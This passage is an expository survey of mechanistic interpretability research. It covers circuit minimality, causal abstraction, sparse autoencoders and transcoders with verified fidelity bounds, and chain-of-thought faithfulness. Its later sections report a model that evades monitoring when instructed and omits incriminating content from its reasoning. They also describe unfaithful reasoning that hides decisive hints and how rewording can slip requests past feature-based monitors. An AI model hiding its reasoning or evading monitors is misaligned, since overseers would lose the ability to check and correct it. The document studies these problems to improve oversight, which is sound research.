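Researchers generally prefer small circuits because they are easier to interpret, but "minimal" can mean several things. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that combines the values of six components by exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 when exactly one of two values is 1. The components are v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂ and v₆ = x₂ ⊕ x₂ = 0. Because v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, the network's output is x₂.

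| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit works | v₁ |

Adding components to a circuit can break it, whereas a sufficient explanation stays sufficient when more pixels are fixed. In this example, v₁ works alone, but v₁ and v₂ together give x₂ ⊕ x₁. This provably cannot happen if the circuit must have both kinds of robustness, the patching region includes the input region, and every combination of values from different inputs counts as possible. Under these conditions, one greedy pass gives a subset-minimal circuit.

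Finding the smallest circuit is harder. The program looks for small groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one, then chooses the smallest set that contains at least one member of each group. Contrastive and sufficient explanations are related in the same way. Using groups of up to three components gave a lower limit on circuit size. Some circuits found by the greedy search were exactly that size, which proves that no smaller ones exist.

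A proved circuit shows which filters are enough to reproduce the output in a region, but not what any of them detects. The method also works only on networks small enough for the verifier, which do not yet include the large language models where researchers most often look for circuits.

### Causal abstraction

The two replaceability axioms and the circuit tests intervene in a network by overriding some of its internal values. Causal abstraction is the general theory of when such interventions show that a network carries out an algorithm. It represents both as sets of variables, each calculated from others. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) state the central condition as

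τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The map τ translates the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and ω translates the intervention. Intervening in the network and then translating the result must therefore give the same answer as making the corresponding intervention in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the theory in detail, shows that the standard kind of abstraction combines three operations: ignoring variables, merging variables and merging values.

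Geiger and colleagues use a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is yes if both pairs match or if neither does. The proposed algorithm compares the objects in each pair, then compares the two results. In a small network they built by hand, the first two hidden neurons compute ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). These values are equal only if x₁ = x₂, so together they represent the result for the first pair.

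To test this, we can give the network two matching pairs and replace those two neurons' values with values recorded when the first pair did not match. The algorithm predicts that the answer will change from yes to no. This kind of swap is called an interchange intervention, and the interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the algorithm abstracts the network exactly if the score is 100% and only approximately if it is lower.

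Palumbo and colleagues regard causal abstraction as complementary to their axioms. Causal abstraction has a counterpart to α but not to γ. Interchange intervention accuracy compares only final outputs, so it would not directly reveal the difference between trees and lists that appeared in the 2-SAT network's internal states.

Trained networks rarely store each variable in its own neurons. In a network trained on the pairs task, earlier researchers found the algorithm only after rotating a layer's space of values so that each variable had its own directions. Whether a network implements an algorithm therefore depends on which translations we allow.

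### When the translation does the work

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the translation is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information in the input and that every output is reachable from each layer. Roughly speaking, the translation can then recover the input from a layer's values and compute the algorithm's steps from it.

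Their experiments show that this also happens in practice. They used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which a language model should complete with "Juana". With a flexible non-linear translation, the proposed algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

Two checks help to expose such false matches. One is to test the translation on sentences with names absent from its training data, where it failed. The other is to allow only linear translations, which include rotations. Their scores followed the network's real ability more closely as training progressed, but they would miss information that some networks store in non-linear ways. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a translation should be, and they note that even linear ones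 sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

### Forty-five thousand interpretations

Many answers remain even when the translation is restricted. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to list every circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its outputs perfectly. These circuits had an average of 536 interpretations each as sequences of logic gates, or 45,543 in total. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to locate one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

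A single neuron can be read as more than one logical formula. If it computes ReLU(a + b), its value is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron represents "a or b" if the threshold is set between 0 and 1, and "a and b" if it is set between 1 and 2. Both readings remain possible if the later neurons are consistent with either.

Larger networks had more interpretations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had only one circuit interpretation. In the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits.

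These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for networks with richer tasks. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the added noise, so an interpretation has few chances to fail. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, although the decline stopped being significant after four gates. But published work has the same problem. *Evaluating Explanations* points out that the two earlier interpretations of group-operation networks contradict each other. Neither gave Wu, Jaburi and colleagues a useful accuracy guarantee.

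### Does an interpretation have to be unique?

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) replies that interpretations should not be unique, because they depend on the chosen level of detail. At one extreme, every network is a perfect but useless interpretation of itself. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because Méloux and colleagues held the purpose and the method of simplification fixed and still found interpretations that assign different algorithms to the same network.

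Another reply is to choose between the rival explanations on other grounds. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends virtues from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and success on new data. It also favours explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that no small change would improve their balance of accuracy and complexity. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity alone can decide between them, since rejecting a completely different algorithm for needing one more node seems arbitrary. Testing on new data seems more promising, and it exposed the false matches in Sutter and colleagues' experiment. Geiger and colleagues also argue that generalization and prediction are the best setting for studying which translations to allow.

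*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests that researchers should claim only what stays the same across all the interpretations that fit the evidence. For example, if every working circuit contains a certain neuron, they can say that the neuron is necessary even if they cannot say which logic gate it represents.

For some purposes, any of the interpretations is good enough. Méloux and colleagues mention the pragmatic view that an explanation need only help people predict or control the network. This view can also apply to proofs about outputs, because a valid bound remains valid even if other interpretations would have led to it. But the choice of interpretation matters if the safety argument depends on the mechanism itself, for example on a claim that the network never uses a certain variable, because another interpretation that passes the same tests might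 include that variable.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers on mechanistic interpretability and found none with a section on the assumptions that would justify its causal claims. Many presented a good test score as causal support, although "validation is not identification". A second audit, in which two people coded 30 papers, had similar results, but the exact counts depended on the coding rules. Lin and Liu want researchers to state whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions, stress-test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. Palumbo and colleagues' test without the boosted neuron values is one such stress test, since it shows how much of the agreement depends on γ.

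## Language models: how closely readable replacements match the model

Hadad and colleagues proved their circuits correct on image networks small enough for a verifier to analyse whole. Language models are far larger, and their individual neurons are hard to interpret, so researchers usually train a second, more readable network to imitate part of the model and interpret that instead. An auditor who sees an active "pathogen" feature is observing the replacement network, and the finding applies to the model only to the extent that the two match.

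### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks like those of the transformer that solved 2-SAT, each with an attention step and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that works on one token at a time. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream:

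H′ₖ = Hₖ₋₁ + Attnₖ(Hₖ₋₁)

Hₖ = H′ₖ + MLPₖ(H′ₖ)

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, compare the residual stream to a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. An engineer can see which tokens an attention step draws on. The MLP is harder to read because each of its neurons can have several meanings.

A replacement network has far more neurons than the part it stands for, and its training keeps all but a few of them at zero for any one input. Researchers call these neurons features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs the residual stream h at one layer:

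SAE(h) = W_dec φ(W_enc h + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ h

The matrix W_enc calculates a value for each feature, φ sets most of these values to zero, and W_dec turns the rest back into a stream vector. In some replacement networks φ is ReLU. In others it keeps only values above a learned threshold (JumpReLU) or only the K largest (TopK). A transcoder uses the same formula but learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input:

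TC(h′) = W_dec φ(W_enc h′ + b_enc) + b_dec ≈ MLP(h′)

An autoencoder describes what the stream contains at one point, and a transcoder describes one step of the computation. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model whose stream has 768 values, each has 24,576 features. Another language model labels each feature by summarizing the texts that activate it.

An autoencoder with five neurons can illustrate this on the small network that stored five features as directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. Each neuron measures the stream along one direction and subtracts 0.31. If one feature is present with strength 1, its neuron has the value 0.69 and the other four are at zero, so we can read off which feature it is. The decoder then multiplies by 1.45, which restores the strength of 1. But a feature of strength 0.5 leaves only 0.19, which the decoder turns into 0.28, so the autoencoder identifies the right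 feature but reconstructs it at little more than half its strength.

### Matching half of the next tokens

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* introduced the method on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found transcoders at least as sparse, faithful and readable as autoencoders. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, then applied a variant to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model made by their company, Anthropic, with up to 30 million features. In this cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer and can write to every later one. If a^j holds the feature values at layer j, the reconstructed MLP output at layer k is

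ŷ^k = W^(1→k) a^1 + W^(2→k) a^2 + … + W^(k→k) a^k

In one test, readable replacements stood in for every MLP in an 18-layer research model at once. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test covered only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so easy tokens did not inflate the figure. Matching the original is difficult partly because each layer's errors feed into the next.

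Ameisen and colleagues remove the mismatch for a single prompt by adding each layer's exact reconstruction error back in and holding the attention patterns fixed. The outputs then match exactly, but only for that prompt. We can do the same with the surrogate 1.5·|x| for the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x). At x = 0.5 the surrogate gives 0.75 instead of 0.5, so we subtract 0.25 to make it exact there. At x = −1, however, the corrected surrogate gives 1.25, which is further from the network's output of 2 than the uncorrected 1.5.

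They use the corrected version to draw a graph of which features contributed to the output. One prompt gives a made-up name, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an opening bracket and the letter N, and the model continues with "DAG". The graph shows features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activating features for their first letters, which then support "DAG". The full graph can have millions of connections, so they prune it, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. The graph also doesn't show why the attention steps focused on particular positions.

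Ameisen and colleagues warn that the corrected replacement may still use different mechanisms from the model's. To test this, they changed the model's own internal values along a feature's direction and checked whether other features and the output responded as the graph predicted. The responses generally matched the predictions qualitatively, with some deviations.

*Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a reason for such deviations. It describes a network that solves its task in two steps, and argues that a cross-layer transcoder with a single layer of features can reconstruct the network's outputs perfectly while missing the intermediate step. Training penalizes active features, and one feature that writes to several layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of two. An auditor would therefore see the right answer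 explained by a computation the model did not perform.

### Synonyms and the top 20 features

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, test whether an interpretation still holds when the wording changes. They took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, chose the word in each with the most dictionary senses, and paraphrased the text before it. A minor paraphrase replaces one word with a synonym, a medium one replaces every content word, and for a major one, a language model fully rephrases the text.

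For each sentence and layer, they recorded the stream at the chosen word for every paraphrase and took the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. These ranges form a box. A gradient search then looked inside the box for the point whose 20 most active features differed most from those of the original sentence. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features in both lists by the number in either. The table gives the overlap in the worst layer:

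| Model | Replacement | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rephrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Autoencoder | 0.27 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| GPT-2 | Transcoder | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Transcoder | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Transcoder | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Autoencoder | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
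| Llama 3.2 1B | Transcoder | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.12 |

An overlap of 0.27 means eight or nine of the 20 features remain, and 0.05 means about two. GPT-2's autoencoder is the extreme case. Its overlap after one synonym substitution is 0.37, averaged over its layers.

Their opening example is a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight features most active at the word "culture" have biological labels. Within the box defined by minor wording changes, such as "someone" to "somebody", the search found a point where none of those four was in the top eight. An auditor who blocks requests by reading features would have let this request through.

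However, the search ranged over the whole box, and most points in a box may not correspond to any sentence. The figures therefore show how far the overlap can fall within the range of internal values that paraphrases span. The paraphrases themselves may keep more of their features.

### Equivalence within δ

Stable features are not enough. An autoencoder with the same 20 features active for every input would have a perfect overlap of 1 and reveal nothing about the model. Ladner and Althoff therefore also require the replacement to compute nearly the same values. For a set B of stream vectors, a replacement is δ-equivalent to the model if, for every h in B,

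‖h − SAE(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for an autoencoder, or ‖MLP(h) − TC(h)‖∞ ≤ δ for a transcoder

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest difference in any single coordinate. To prove such a bound, they join the two networks into one that outputs their difference, much as Hadad and colleagues joined a network with its circuit. They then give the combined network to CORA, the verification toolbox used earlier for merging neurons.

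For x between −1 and 1, the two-neuron network and its surrogate 1.5·|x| differ by −0.5x, which never exceeds 0.5 in size. Separate interval analyses put both outputs in [0, 3], so they allow a difference of 3. CORA instead bounds each neuron's output between two sloping lines. ReLU(x), for example, lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5. These bounds put the network's output in −0.5x + [0, 1.5] and the surrogate's in [0, 1.5], so the difference lies in −0.5x + [−1.5, 1.5] and never exceeds 2 in size. A search for bad inputs would find a difference of 0.5, and the proof guarantees at most 2, so together they place the smallest valid δ between 0.5 and 2.

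Although the replacement's width could make this slow, it has only one nonlinear layer between two linear ones, so CORA can reduce GPT-2's 24,576 features to a single 768-by-768 matrix and a set of error intervals. The program lowers δ after each proof and raises it after each failure. The median time for one sentence and layer was about 1.4 minutes on a laptop. Ladner and Althoff also had the added steps of their soundness argument checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

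In GPT-2's first layer, the autoencoder's output was typically within 1 of the stream in every coordinate, which is about how much the changed inputs move the stream. The mismatch grew in later layers, where Ladner and Althoff consider it arguably too large for meaningful interpretation. The differences found by searching also grew, so the loose bounds are not the only cause.

The other models showed the same trend, with wider gaps between the differences the search found and the bounds the verifier proved. Llama's autoencoder keeps only the 32 largest of its 131,072 features. After a full rephrasing, there were typically 131,037 features that the verifier could neither place among the 32 nor rule out. It still proved a median bound of 1.9 in one early layer, where the search found differences of 0.19.

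### Training for a smaller bound

Ordinary autoencoder training minimizes reconstruction error on recorded inputs. Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for layer 6 of GPT-2 with an extra penalty on the size of the difference set that the verifier calculates around each input. This cut the proved bound by about 90%. It also reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, which shortened the readout.

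Retraining greatly improved the bound from a poor starting point, but the median was still about 50, while the boxes of paraphrases extended a median of only 0.69 from their centres. Because the bound is for the worst of 768 coordinates, one badly reconstructed coordinate may account for much of it.

Retraining also has a drawback for ordinary inputs. In a separate test with much smaller boxes, where each coordinate could vary by only 0.01, retraining raised the median bound from 11 to 30. When each coordinate could vary by 0.1, it lowered the bound from 320 to 95. An engineer would have to choose between accuracy on familiar text and a tighter guarantee when the wording changes.

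Closer agreement did little to stabilize the top 20 features. A feature provably stays in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest possible value in the box. Only two or three of the original 20 met this condition, even after retraining. If three are certain to stay, the original and new top 20 are guaranteed to share at least 3 of at most 37 distinct features, an overlap of only 0.08.

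Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of the one-synonym paraphrases. A faithful replacement should change its features when the model changes its computation, so low overlap is evidence against an interpretation only when the model itself is robust. Small values of δ do not show that the model is robust.

Ladner and Althoff also check layers one at a time. They build each box from a sample of paraphrases recorded at that layer, so another paraphrase might fall outside it. To verify the whole model, they would have to start from all allowed wordings and show that every possible output of each block fits inside the next block's box. At layer 6 the boxes are about five times too small for this. A replacement may also lack a feature for some unsafe concept, and then an auditor would never see that concept. δ-equivalence also does not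 cover the labels, which another language model wrote.

### A guarantee for typical text

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, ask for less: that an autoencoder preserve the model's predictions on average over a distribution of text. They replace one layer's stream with its reconstruction, run the rest of the model unchanged, and bound the original model's expected loss R(M) by

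R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δ·η

R(proxy) is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and ε is the average change in loss it causes. The last term allows for new text that needs features absent from the calibration data, where η is the probability of such text and Δ is the most it can increase the loss. The paper estimates all three terms from held-out text and adds a margin for sampling error.

For Llama-3-8B at layer 30, the terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, and the margin brings the bound to 7.9 bits. Assigning every token equal probability would give 16.97 bits, so the bound is informative. At layer 4 the terms add up to 26.3 bits, so more testing could not bring the bound below 16.97. The same is true of layers 8, 12 and 16.

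Ladner and Althoff seem to disagree with Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal because the two papers measure fidelity differently. Ladner and Althoff, who found later layers less faithful, measured the largest difference in a layer's own values, without scaling it to the size of those values. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal measured the effect on the final prediction, and a small error early in Llama-3-8B grows as it passes through the remaining layers. In GPT-2, they found little difference between layers. Before choosing a layer to read, an auditor therefore has to decide whether fidelity to the layer's values or to the final prediction matters.

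Beating random guesses is also a low standard. The layer 20 reconstruction meets it, although it left the most likely next token unchanged only 36% of the time. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal point out that testing the model directly bounds its loss much more tightly. Their certificate is useful as a test of the autoencoder.

### The case for reading features anyway

Testing a model's outputs cannot rule out that it behaves well only when it is tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to study what happens inside models, but also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk.

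Anthropic and other laboratories use replacement networks mainly to generate hypotheses. Researchers use a graph to identify where one feature may drive another, then test this by intervening on the original model. Ribeiro and his co-authors used LIME in the same way to find that a classifier relied on snow. A replacement used this way can be wrong half the time and still save a lot of work. Anthropic released its software in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing a model's steps. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, have since replicated and extended the method.

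This defence works for research on a chosen prompt. It is weaker for a monitor that uses features to decide which requests to block, because the people the monitor is meant to stop can choose their wording.

Large reconstruction errors may also matter less than they appear to. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested how well autoencoders and transcoders recover the features of a model whose true features were known. The autoencoder had the easier task because it receives the values it must reconstruct as input, while the transcoder has to predict them. The transcoder still did better on every measure in every configuration. Transcoders generally had the larger error in Ladner and Althoff's tests, so the network with the smaller δ is not necessarily the one with the right features.

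*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether MLPs need to be replaced with transcoders. Its simplest method keeps only some of an MLP's own neurons, which alone reproduces the model poorly. With one linear map trained to correct the output, the method matched the predictions of several models better than transcoders did. It still matched the values inside the layer less well, so some of what transcoders capture does not affect behaviour. An auditor who reads the model's own neurons has less to prove about faithfulness, but those neurons are often hard to interpret, which is why researchers turned to replacements.

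### Written reasoning as an explanation

Many language models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer, and anyone can read it without training a second network. These models resemble the self-explaining learners that Seshia and his co-authors hoped for, except that those learners would give their explanations in a language with a defined meaning. A chain of thought is ordinary text, and it need not describe the computation that produced the answer.

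One way to test whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer is to put a hint in the question. If the model switches to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, its reasoning has left out something that decided the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that researchers have often found this. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another test, which is to shorten the reasoning, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If it does not, the answer did not depend on that part of the text. The tests detect different faults, since a model can rely on every line it writes and still omit the hint.

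The results vary with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, but the comparison used only one type of hint and one multiple-choice test. According to *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. On other problems it can be "performative", meaning that the model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Written reasoning is therefore better evidence of how a model does a long calculation than of how it reaches a decision it can make in one step.

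These findings may not carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, states that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring when testers instructed it to. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* (2026) quotes stronger wording from the model's safety card, which reports a "substantial decrease".

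OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade its monitors, and that in other tests Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the text and infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the earlier evidence that models reason more faithfully when a task requires reasoning. However, all of these measurements are OpenAI's own, and the company concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

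Design changes could leave models with fewer readable steps. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about looped transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing a token. The experts Fortune cites feared that other companies would take the technique further, until no readable steps remained. They did not claim that it had necessarily made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

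Researchers have also begun to compare the text with readings from inside the model. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It estimates which concepts an internal state makes the model more likely to express, by averaging the state's causal effect on later outputs over many contexts. It uses the model's own internal values, so it needs no replacement network. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarizes the paper as arguing that most of a model's processing lies outside the privileged part available for report and deliberate reasoning. If so, even an honest written explanation would leave out most of the computation.

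*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) uses readings of this kind to look for reasoning that misrepresents the model's computation. It tracks the concepts through the model's layers as the reasoning progresses, and finds that faithful and unfaithful cases differ more in how content moves between layers than within any single layer. Learning that difference requires examples labelled as faithful or unfaithful, and those labels usually come from tests such as planted hints. A detector trained on those labels may therefore miss kinds of omission that the tests do not cover.
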